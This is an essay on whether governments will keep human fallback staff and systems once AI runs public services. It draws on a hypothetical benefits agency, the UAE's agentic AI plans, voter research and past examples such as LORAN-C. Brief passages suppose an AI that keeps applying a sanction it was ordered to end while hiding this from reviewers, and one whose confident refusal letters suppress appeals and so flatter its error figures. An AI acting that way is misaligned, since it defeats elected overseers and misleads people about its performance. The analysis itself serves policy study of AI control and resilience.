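# Whether governments would keep human fallback capacity once AI outperforms their staff

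## What a human fallback for AI-run government work is

A human fallback is the people, systems and plans that let a government run a function without the AI that normally runs it. Hospitals keep paper charts for when the records system fails, and a tax or benefits office that runs on AI could keep something similar. If AI does the work faster, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes than staff did, someone must justify the expense of the remaining staff every year, even though the AI has worked so far. Whether governments would keep paying for a fallback depends on budgets and institutions as much as on technology.

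Suppose a benefits agency once employed 1,000 caseworkers, who decided 2 million cases a year at $50 each, or $100 million in total. AI now decides the cases for $2 each, or $4 million a year. The agency still employs 100 of the old caseworkers in case the AI fails, at a cost of $10 million a year. This backup costs two and a half times as much as the AI, but the agency's total spending has still fallen from $100 million to $14 million a year.

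The team is also too small to replace the AI. At the old pace of 2,000 cases per person per year, 100 people can decide 200,000 cases, a tenth of the load. They could keep paying claimants with no other income while everyone else waited.

### Standby team, parallel system, switch-off plan

Those 100 people are a standby team, meaning staff who stay able to take over AI-run work, whether or not they do other work meanwhile. They might spend most of the year answering telephones or investigating fraud, but on any working day they could open a claim, gather the evidence, apply the current rules and authorise a payment, all without a recommendation from the AI. To do this, they need up-to-date knowledge, working log-ins and the legal authority to sign.

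They also need a parallel system, which is a second way of doing the same work that the agency keeps running, or ready to run, beside the AI. In the benefits agency this could be the old claims software, provided that someone updates its tables whenever the legislature changes a rate, or a paper form and a counter in a local office. If caseworkers can reach a claimant's file only through the AI's own interface, they won't be able to open it when that interface goes down.

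A switch-off plan is a written and tested procedure for withdrawing an AI system and moving its work elsewhere. It sets out who may order the withdrawal, which of the agency's about 38,000 new cases a week go to the standby team first, what happens to half-finished claims, and how the agency checks the AI's work before bringing it back. An agency could move its cases to another supplier's model, which may be sensible, but that is not a human fallback. It also helps little if one corrupted data feed misleads both models. Engineers call a single fault that disables both the main system and its backup a common-cause failure.

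An agency can have any one of these without the others, but it would get little for its money. It could not pay claimants if its skilled staff had no files to work from, or if nobody remembered how to use its well-kept claims system.

### Why oversight is not fallback

Governments that adopt AI often promise to keep humans involved. They usually mean human oversight, in which people check or approve what an AI does while it runs. An agency can have plenty of oversight without having a fallback.

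An official in a benefits agency might approve 300 AI decisions a day. For each one, she sees the claimant's income, the relevant rule and a proposed award on a screen, and checks for anything odd. Before the AI arrived, a caseworker might have decided about nine cases a day, because the work included finding the documents, telephoning the employer and working out which rule applied. The approving official does none of that work, so she may be excellent at spotting a strange award but unable to produce a correct one from a bare application, especially if the agency hired her after the AI arrived.

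Fallback capacity can also exist without oversight. A standby team that never sees a live AI decision provides no oversight, but it may be perfectly able to take the work back. Some arrangements provide both. If reviewers had to decide a case themselves before seeing the AI's answer, they would check the system and keep their own skills in use. But this costs far more per case than having them approve the AI's answer with a click, which gives an agency that bought AI to save money an obvious reason not to do it.

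### What it protects against

The most obvious danger is an outage. If a data centre loses power or an attacker takes the network down, claims pile up. An agency can wait out a short outage, but in a long one it needs people to process the claims.

Systematic error is harder to notice. Suppose the AI misreads a new rule on housing costs and underpays every tenant who has a lodger. Caseworkers misread rules too, but 1,000 of them will rarely all misread the same rule in the same way, so their disagreements reveal the mistake. Once the agency finds the AI's error, it has to stop the AI from deciding those claims, and someone else must decide them until it is fixed.

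A supplier may also withdraw a model that works properly. The supplier could go bankrupt, retire the product, disagree with the government over price or permitted uses, or obey an order from its own government to stop serving foreign customers.

The last danger is a system that stops obeying the elected government. For example, a new government might order the agency to end a particular sanction, and the system might keep applying it in ways that reviewers cannot easily see. Training may have left the system with aims that nobody intended, or an insider or intruder may control it. Ministers will want to switch it off in either case, but they have little practical power to do so if that would leave 2 million cases undecided.

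Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegating to AI becomes a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation when people have no realistic way to reverse it. Delegation alone is not such a loss, because people may keep decision rights, "replacement options" and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A human fallback gives a single agency a way to reverse its own delegation.

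The fact that AI makes fewer mistakes than staff is only a limited reason to give up a human fallback. Average accuracy measures how well a system decides cases while it is running and doing what its owners want, so it bears mainly on the risk of systematic error. Even there, it doesn't show whether the errors are related. If a system decides two million cases a year, an error rate of 1 per cent could mean 20,000 unrelated mistakes or 20,000 identical ones against one group of claimants. A system that never errs can still lose its power supply or its supplier's support. And a system that followed someone else's instructions could decide ordinary claims flawlessly, which would make it harder to catch.

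### "Outperforms" and "cut"

Two words in the question are ambiguous. The first is "outperforms", because an AI can be better than staff on average and much worse in rare cases. Suppose that the agency's caseworkers got 3 per cent of cases wrong and the AI gets 1 per cent wrong, so errors fall from 60,000 a year to 20,000. Suppose also that 2,000 cases each year involve something unusual, such as pensions from two countries, and that the AI gets 1,200 of these wrong where caseworkers got 200 wrong. Anyone looking only at total errors would miss the 1,000 extra ones in these cases, because the total has still fallen by 40,000. Yet these may be the very cases for which an agency would want experienced people.

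AI may also only appear to outperform staff. If the agency measures errors by counting successful appeals, and the AI writes refusal letters so confident that fewer claimants appeal, the recorded error rate drops whether or not the AI makes fewer errors. The most important situation is the one budget officials are likely to face, where they have good average figures and reason to trust them, but little information about rare cases.

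"Cut" is just as ambiguous. The agency could abolish the standby team, which would save $10 million and show up in the accounts. It could instead underfund the team, by not replacing people who leave, cancelling exercises and letting the old software fall out of date. Or it could keep all 100 posts and the whole $10 million while the staff go six years without deciding a claim. The team would then be a nominal fallback, which exists on paper and in the budget but could not do the work. This is arguably worse than abolition, because ministers would still rely on the team.

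A government that has moved a function to AI still has a human fallback only if two conditions hold. It must keep funding, in every budget, enough people, systems and plans to run the essential part of that function without the AI, and these must be able to do so when needed. The question is whether governments will meet both conditions once the AI's average results beat those of the staff who used to do the work.

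### The UAE's two-year target

The United Arab Emirates has set a date by which human fallback will be a practical matter. In April 2026 its Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a chain of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and lists lower operating costs among the benefits. Over those two years the government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards.

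That text provides for a phased rollout with continuous assessment, but it doesn't mention standby staff, parallel systems or a procedure for withdrawing an agent. The official account of the May framework, Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, doesn't mention them either. Under that framework, each ministry or federal entity forms a team under its own head, sets targets and measures its progress. Neither text requires an entity to keep a fallback. An omission from a press release is weak evidence, since governments do not usually publish their continuity plans, and ministries may have some.

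By November the target had softer wording. According to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM on the meeting that approved a full strategy, the government now seeks "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of its operations, services and procedures. This could be a retreat from autonomy or only a translator's choice, since the Arabic term officials use for agentic AI literally means "assistant AI". The strategy's other reported targets include halving the time operations take and improving the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent, but WAM lists no target for work that staff can still do unaided.

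Officials have said much more about oversight. In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described a "control tower" to which every federal AI agent must connect. It logs each agent's actions, and both people and AI systems audit the logs continuously, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. A ministry could learn from these audits that an agent has gone wrong and should be switched off, but the control tower does not provide anyone to do the agent's work afterwards.

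Al Olama also said the government is leaving about 30 per cent of its services alone for now because the risk of a mistake exceeds its tolerance. He called any effect of an agent's decision on a person's livelihood "a red line", so the invented benefits agency would presumably keep its caseworkers. It is less clear how the principle applies in practice, since Gulf News lists tax auditing among the first uses of the agents, and a tax audit can affect a livelihood. Because the government excluded services based on the risk of a wrong decision, it could hand more of them to AI as accuracy improved, even though the dangers of an outage or a supplier's withdrawal would remain.

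The UAE does have some protection against a supplier's withdrawal. According to Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*, its shared platform for agents, FedAI, will offer commercial models as well as open-source models that run on infrastructure under national control, and officials can add new ones. A ministry that lost one model could switch to another. But the platform gives federal entities a single point of access to all the models, and a fault there could stop agents in many ministries at once. Sienicki and Sienicki warn in general terms that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. During a platform outage, only people and systems that work without the platform would help.

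Staff will probably still be there, at least at first. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying "Human leads, AI enables", and the government plans to train 80,000 federal employees, but the training is in using AI agents. Nine technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, will help staff apply agentic AI in their daily work, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). An employee could complete this training without becoming any better at processing a residency permit by hand.

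Whether parallel systems survive may depend on Mira, an AI assistant through which the public will apply for government services from March 2027. Existing channels will stay open for services that Mira does not yet cover, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026), but officials expect Mira to cover every service before the end of 2027. The headline of Al-Ittihad's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) describes Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services, whereas Emarat Al Youm's *برئاسة محمد بن راشد.. مجلس الوزراء يعتمد «ميره» منصة مُوحدة لخدمات الحكومة* has only "unified". If "exclusive" is accurate, the older websites and apps would close to the public once Mira covers everything, and a ministry whose staff could still process applications by hand would need another way to receive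 them.

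## The view that budget pressure would remove it

If Mira comes to cover every federal service, as officials expect, a UAE ministry that keeps staff able to work without AI will be paying for two ways to do the same job. Its finance officers will ask it to justify the expense every year. People who expect budget pressure to remove human fallback need to believe only that, in one of those years, the ministry won't have a good enough answer.

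### Why the standby team is the obvious saving

The invented benefits agency spends $4 million a year on AI and $10 million on its standby team, so 71% of its spending on deciding claims keeps people ready for work that the AI already does. If the treasury asks for a saving of $5 million, the money has to come from the team, because the whole AI contract costs less than that.

This cost appears in every budget, whereas the benefit appears only when the AI fails. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) describes a similar pattern with hurricanes, where a storm gives voters a chance to learn how good an incumbent is at preparing for one. If the agency's AI has a one-in-twenty chance of failing badly each year, a government has an 81 per cent chance of completing a four-year term without such a failure. A minister is therefore unlikely to get credit for funding the team or blame for cutting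 it.

Years without a failure are also some evidence that the team was a waste, but weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the AI fails badly in one year out of ten or in one year out of a hundred, which gives an average risk of 5.5 per cent a year. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that she has the riskier system is 28 per cent after ten years without a failure. Her average risk should therefore fall by a little over a third, to 3.5 per cent a year. Those ten years should hardly change her view of whether the supplier will fall out with the government the following year.

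Nobody outside the agency has much reason to defend the team either. Claimants get their money from the AI, and most won't know the team exists, so they're unlikely to march to save it the way patients do when a government threatens to close a hospital. The staff will object, but there are only 100 of them, down from 1,000.

Cutting a standby team is also much quicker than rebuilding it, so its defenders have to win the argument every year. A minister can abolish the team in one budget, but a successor who wants it back has to recruit people, find someone who remembers how to decide a claim by hand to train them, and update the old software. Canada let experienced pay staff go before its Phoenix payroll system worked properly, and then spent years hiring people to deal with the errors.

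### Whether voters reward preparation

Ministers might hold out against this pressure if voters thanked them for it. The best-known evidence suggests that voters don't. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied federal spending on natural disasters in almost all of the 3,141 counties of the United States, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each county and election:

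vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share + error

The county effect accounts for places that always lean towards one party, and the year effect accounts for national swings. So b and c measure whether the president's party did unusually well where it had spent unusually much in the three years before the election.

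Healy and Malhotra found that spending on disaster relief won votes, but they detected no such effect for spending on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, which works out at about $27,000 per extra vote. Voters did not reward preparedness even when a president started and finished a project within one term, so the lack of reward was not simply due to a successor getting the credit. Relief itself earned votes only when it went directly to individuals, and money for clearing debris earned none. That is discouraging for a standby team, which gives everyone a little protection but sends no money to voters.

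Ignoring preparedness was expensive. The same authors estimated that a 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so an extra $6.7 million saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. When they also counted the benefits in later cycles, using an interest rate of 4 per cent and assuming that the projects lose 6 per cent of their value each year, the total rose to about $15 for each dollar.

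It would be a mistake to apply that $15 to a human fallback. It is an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to return less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first. They also found no separate effect on damage from spending to improve disaster response, such as training first responders, and a standby team looks much more like a trained fire crew than a levee. Fire crews may save lives, but the damage figures cover only property and crops.

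Voters do notice some kinds of preparation. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger sees. Hurricane Katrina similarly raised public concern about flood defences, but not for long. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, so these figures probably exaggerate the fall, but concern had faded there before. The city's earlier levee programme began after a hurricane in 1965, and its completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, three years after Katrina struck. A spectacular AI failure might likewise bring standby teams a few years of generous funding.

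Some political scientists think this literature underrates voters. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked people what they wanted. In their own 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Real ballots provide some evidence too. Voters passed 82 per cent of the 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness that state legislatures referred to them at general elections between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects in a similar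 period.

Both results could be right. The survey told respondents whether each governor had increased spending on prevention or relief, but hardly any voters know this in a real election. Gilens and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports Short's view that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more in prevention. A government that publicised its standby teams might therefore find more support than it expected. But standby teams are less visible than levees, so without a deliberate effort to show people the team, a minister would get little credit for keeping it, even from voters who might approve if they knew about it.

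Telling voters more might not be enough. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for them. These voters still re-elect the incumbents at very high rates, and would punish one who spent more. They do so because politicians' motives are private in the model, so a voter who sees a large bill for prevention can't tell whether the politician wants to protect her or has some other use for the money. In the benefits agency, a minister who keeps 100 people ready for a failure that never comes may be prudent, or she may be looking after a union that supports her party. Cutting the team would at least clear her of the suspicion that she is favouring the union.

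A model like this shows that underspending does not require foolish voters, but it can't show how common the problem is. The survey evidence gives some reason to doubt that distrust is the main obstacle. When Gilens and colleagues gave respondents a list of reasons to prefer relief to prevention, the respondents found the danger of corruption less persuasive than several others.

Ministers may let expertise go for reasons other than saving money. *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?* (Clark and Patty, 2020) models an elected government deciding whether to adopt a policy that may reduce expertise in the civil service, when a disaster may lie ahead. Governments often have to give unelected officials some discretion over policy to build and keep that expertise. A government that dislikes how officials use this discretion may accept the loss of expertise and fail when the disaster comes. For example,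 caseworkers who can run the benefits system without AI can also delay applying a rule they think is cruel. If this is right, a standby team could lose its funding even in a year with plenty of money.

### If the state no longer needs the workers

All of this assumes that voters who want the team back can still make a government listen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this may not last. They say states serve their citizens tolerably well partly because they need those citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Officials and soldiers can also question or refuse orders. If AI supplies the revenue and does the work, elections may continue, but politicians will have less to lose by ignoring the result.

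The same paper describes incentives that would affect a standby team. AI may cost less than human administrators in the long run, and an AI system under proper control does not build an independent power base or challenge its superiors out of conviction. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skills for it, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid. The paper applies this idea to the economy, but the same thing could easily happen in a government office. A benefits agency that expects AI in three years has little reason to train a new caseworker today, so its human fallback could be weak before anyone tries to cut it.

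Kulveit and colleagues can cite historical work, such as the sociologist Charles Tilly's, on how rulers' reliance on their people helped to make states more responsive. Their claims about the future rest largely on reasoning about incentives and on an analogy with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need less from their taxpayers. They do not test whether a government that automates its offices becomes less responsive, or whether it dismisses the staff who could take the work back. Most of their predictions about states are hedged with "could" or "might". This is reasonable, since no country has yet reached the situation they describe, but it leaves the most important step in their argument as a conjecture.

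The rentier analogy also gives little support to the prediction that governments would cut staff. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, repeats the analogy and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Gulf governments have used oil money to give large numbers of citizens secure public jobs, often with little regard for whether there was work for them. Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states distribute wealth to keep important groups loyal. So a government that no longer needed its staff might keep paying them for political reasons while their skills decayed, leaving it with many officials but only a nominal fallback.

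The budget argument does not depend on *Gradual Disempowerment* being right. An agency in a healthy democracy could lose its standby team within five years just because its budget was tight. If the paper is right, the loss would be harder to reverse, because the people who wanted the team back would have less power to insist on it.

### How small risks add up

If a fallback has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each annual budget, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten in a row and a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty. In general, if the chance of surviving each budget is p, the chance of surviving n budgets is p to the power n. The table gives the results for several invented values of p.

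| Chance of surviving each budget | Still there after ten | Still there after twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every year | 35% | 12% |
| 95% every year | 60% | 36% |
| 99% every year | 90% | 82% |
| 95% in the first year, one point lower each year after | 37% | 4% |
| Half of all fallbacks at 99%, the other half at 81% | 51% | 42% |

The first three rows assume that the team's chance of surviving a budget never changes, that each budget is independent of earlier ones, and that a fallback never returns once a government has cut it. Real budgets are unlikely to work like this. If every year without a failure makes the team look more wasteful, its chance of surviving falls over time, as in the fourth row. A team that starts with a 95 per cent chance is then more likely than not to be cut within ten years.

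The last row shows an error in the other direction. A government will presumably defend a fallback for air traffic control harder than one for fishing licences. In this row, half of the fallbacks are nearly safe and half are in serious danger, so their average chance of surviving the first budget is 90 per cent, the same as in the first row. The vulnerable ones are cut early, leaving mostly the safer ones. After twenty budgets 42 per cent survive, compared with 12 per cent in the first row. Using the 12 per cent figure as a forecast therefore assumes that all fallbacks are equally easy to cut.

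Governments can also restore a fallback they have cut. Suppose that each year a government has a 10 per cent chance of cutting an existing fallback and a 5 per cent chance of restoring one it has cut. In the long run the fallback would exist a third of the time (5 / (5 + 10)), but the AI might fail in one of the other years. Agencies may also make their cuts together, since a recession could put every standby team in a government at risk in the same year. If those agencies share an AI platform, they could all need their teams at the same time.

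Teams are more commonly lost through gradual cuts than through abolition. Suppose each annual budget cuts the team's staff by 5 per cent in the name of efficiency. The arithmetic is the same as in the second row of the table, except that the decline is certain rather than a matter of chance. The agency has about 60 of its 100 people after ten years and 36 after twenty. At the old pace those 36 could decide 72,000 cases a year, under 4 per cent of the load, even though no minister had decided to give up the fallback.

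### Two backups that GPS made look unnecessary

Before satellite navigation, many ships and aircraft used LORAN-C, a network of radio transmitters on land. A receiver worked out its position from differences in the arrival times of pulses from several stations. GPS, the American satellite system, was more accurate and worked all over the world, so LORAN-C lost most of its users. It still had one advantage, because its powerful signals were much harder to jam than the faint ones from GPS satellites. A panel of experts advised the government to upgrade it as a backup for GPS, but the Obama administration called it obsolete and proposed closing it to save money.

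Congress allowed the Coast Guard to switch the system off only if its commandant certified that ships would be safe without it and the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need it as a backup for GPS. Both did so, and the American transmissions ended in February 2010. This safeguard was weaker than it looked because both officials served in the administration that had proposed the shutdown to save money.

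Eight years later Congress again wanted a backup. The National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018 ordered the Department of Transportation to set up a land-based alternative to the GPS timing signal, which telephone networks and power grids use to synchronise their equipment. The system was to be running within two years. However, the law required this only if Congress appropriated the money, and Congress did not provide the money to build a national system in that time. By the deadline, candidate technologies had only been demonstrated, and later money went to further trials.

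LORAN-C was cut in a single budget, and an act of Congress could not reverse the cut without money. This fits the budget argument very well. It does not prove that closing LORAN-C was a mistake, since the United States has had no long national GPS outage in which it would have been needed. The closure also involved one machine replacing another, with far fewer jobs at stake than in a benefits agency.

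The US Navy's experience is more encouraging. In 1998 the Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position with a sextant, an accurate clock and tables of the stars. Sextants are cheap, but the course took up time that midshipmen could spend learning something more modern. In 2015, without the loss of a ship to prompt it, the academy began teaching the subject again because of worries that an enemy might interfere with GPS.

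The Naval Academy could bring back celestial navigation fairly easily because the knowledge had survived elsewhere and the method had not changed. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing examination. A benefits agency that dismissed its caseworkers could not turn to another organization where people still decided claims by hand, and its rules would have changed many times since the last person left. It would be in a worse position than the Navy even if restoring the team cost no more than restoring a course. And for 17 years, new Navy officers still left the academy without the skill. A few lessons since then would not make them quick or accurate with a sextant in bad weather.

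### The cases that people remember

Both examples come from a biased sample. LORAN-C is well known because Congress regretted losing it, and celestial navigation made the news because it came back. Hardly anyone writes about a backup that a ministry kept for forty years without incident, or one that it scrapped and never missed. Electricity, civil defence and medical supplies offer more examples of reduced reserves, but adding them does not remove the bias. Ten bad cases could come from twenty backups or from a thousand, which would imply very different odds for a standby team.

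A fair test would list the backups that existed when a better system arrived, before anyone knew how things would turn out, and follow all of them for twenty years. Healy and Malhotra's spending record is not quite such a test, since it covers disaster preparedness generally rather than staff whom AI has overtaken. But it includes every federal programme that they could classify and identify in the data, whether or not it ended badly. Excluding a later programme of grants to fire departments, the federal government spent $1.41 per person on preparing for natural disasters in the three years before the 1988 election. It spent $1.00, $1.11 and $1.59 in the next three cycles, then 53 cents before the 2004 election. Over the same period, relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per person.

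Preparedness spending stayed small for four cycles but did not disappear. A change of priorities after September 2001 seems to have cut it by two thirds. If the grants to fire departments, most of which were for terrorism, count as preparedness, spending rose to $3.55 per person before the 2004 election. The government seems to have moved money to the danger that had frightened people most recently, rather than steadily eliminating waste. A standby team might therefore survive many ordinary budgets and still lose its funding when ministers become afraid of something else.

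## The view that it would survive

Some people expect human fallback capacity to survive because governments keep many things they could save money by cutting. For example, the United States kept spending on disaster preparedness through four election cycles, although researchers could not detect that the spending won any votes.

They argue that ministries seldom dismiss large numbers of permanent staff at once, and usually wait for people to retire. Unions fight for jobs, and the public tends to side with them when services get worse. People who are refused money want to put their case to a person. When a machine fails in public, more people support the older way. These pressures could preserve a fallback even if no minister valued one for its own sake. The invented benefits agency might keep several hundred caseworkers because dismissing them was too much trouble, and be glad of them when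 the AI failed.

If these forces are strong, officials will hardly ever try to cut a fallback, and its chance of surviving each budget could be closer to 99 per cent than to 90.

### Slow adoption and human control

The best-known case for expecting gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve very fast while organisations barely change. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired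 and trained workers.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences and developers cannot easily simulate the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to improve them on real roads and could expand each trial only as quickly as safety allowed.

Governments can be slow to adopt new technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. In February 2025, almost 10 per cent of English health trusts had no electronic patient records, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). While adoption is incomplete, people still decide many cases themselves, so an agency has a human fallback without paying extra for one. But this only postpones the question of what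 happens once AI does nearly all the work. The UAE, with its two-year target, is trying to reach that point much sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control afterwards. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do, monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong. They prefer audits, automatic stops and other methods from safety engineering to having a person approve every decision, because the reviewer would end up approving everything without checking or the organisation would lose out to a less careful rival. They admit that organisations will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but think the added risk will deter them, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

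Nearly all of this is human oversight, so it leaves open who would do the work after an auditor ordered the AI to stop. The essay recommends redundancy in critical components, which could include a human fallback, though it doesn't specify one. It also argues that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. Even if this is right, it doesn't apply during an outage, when caseworkers have no AI to help them.

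The commercial check is also weaker in government, since a claimant can't switch to another benefits agency. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can easily trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where it is much harder to show what caused a harm. A tenant who gets $30 a month too little, and has never read the rule on lodgers, is closer to the social media case.

The two authors have since qualified their thesis without giving it up. In their 2025 guide, they concede that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI. In his 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan similarly defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a break. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually without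 AI being much like earlier technologies. Even an agency that took thirty years to automate could end up with no human fallback because nobody there could still do the work.

Narayanan has also become more specific about which human work will last. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he divides most office work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and answering for it. He says AI now writes most software code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing because the first and last parts of the job have expanded. In a benefits agency, the middle part is finding the documents, telephoning the employer and applying the rule, which a standby team would have to do when the AI fails. If Narayanan is right, the agency's staff could keep their jobs but stop practising that work.

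*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), by the same authors, makes a concession that counts more directly against the survival view. It wants governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, but calls the record of policy on resilience "underwhelming" and blames decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures in the United States. The paper is mainly about misuse such as cyberattacks, but a standby team would face the same difficulty. The inertia that makes it hard to dismiss 1,000 caseworkers also makes it hard to set up exercises, maintain a second claims system and agree on a switch-off plan. Inertia can keep existing staff in place, but somebody must deliberately organise them into a fallback.

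*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes institutions as an important source of stability and calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But it criticises people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself, so it would not support keeping the old workforce on principle.

### Governments that kept hiring

Much evidence suggests that governments find it hard to shrink. The Straits Times reports that Dutch government headcount rose by 41 per cent between 2018 and 2025, which is about 5 per cent a year. Britain's civil service grew by more than a third in a decade, to over 500,000 people. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the Dutch bank ING, says the Dutch civil service hired more people after earlier cuts. She questions whether the government will meet the targets in its October 2026 plan to cut 25,000 jobs with the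 help of AI.

France has gone further and said that it won't accept an AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises their dealings with the public. It is giving all public sector workers an AI assistant, which in a ten-month trial cut writing time by about 12 per cent and time spent summarising documents by 16 per cent. Those savings are too small to replace the staff, and for now French officials can do the work without AI because they have never handed it over. France has not yet had to defend its position in a budget where AI could do the whole job for a twenty-fifth of the price, as it can in the invented agency.

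AI may give governments more to do. The Straits Times describes research by Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and colleagues, who documented 84 instances in 11 countries of AI helping people to send governments a surge of complaints, court claims and other requests. Blom expects this to create a need for staff as well. Hiring them would not necessarily strengthen a fallback. Suppose a surge doubled the benefits agency's load to 4 million cases a year. The AI bill would rise from $4 million to $8 million, and the agency might hire people to deal with complaints. Its 100 standby caseworkers could still decide only 200,000 cases, which would be a twentieth of the load instead of a tenth.

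The headcount figures are good evidence that governments don't automatically cut whatever they can. They are much weaker evidence about a government whose AI outperforms its staff, because most of the growth in headcount came before AI could do much of the work. Blom's point about rehiring is also limited, because people a ministry hires after a cut may arrive too late to help when the AI fails.

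### Why airliners still have two pilots

For decades, autopilots have flown airliners for most of each journey, and some can land them in fog. European Union rules still require at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft, and American airline rules set the same minimum.

The aviation industry has asked whether one pilot would be enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two arrangements. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one pilot would fly the whole flight alone. Either arrangement had to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. The researchers used surveys, workshops and flight simulators, and *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the dangers.

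EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the first arrangement was as safe as a normal crew. Its main concerns were detecting that the lone pilot had become incapacitated, tiredness, grogginess after being woken, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and toilet breaks. It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that lightens the workload and monitors the crew, and to prove its benefits on ordinary two-pilot flights first. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

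Pilots' unions had campaigned hard against the change. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argued to the UN's aviation agency that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) notes that EASA's pause followed strong union opposition. That doesn't show the unions caused it, since EASA's safety finding could justify a pause on its own. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the unions were concerned about both safety and job security. In a statement quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, IFALPA calls the finding "not a final verdict".

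A strong union has not always been enough to protect cockpit jobs from automation. Looking only at the second pilot, whose job survived, would overstate how well the profession has resisted it. Airliners once also carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, and airlines dropped each as the equipment improved. The main American pilots' union campaigned to keep a third crew member on new jets, but in 1981 a presidential task force found that a crew of two was sufficient.

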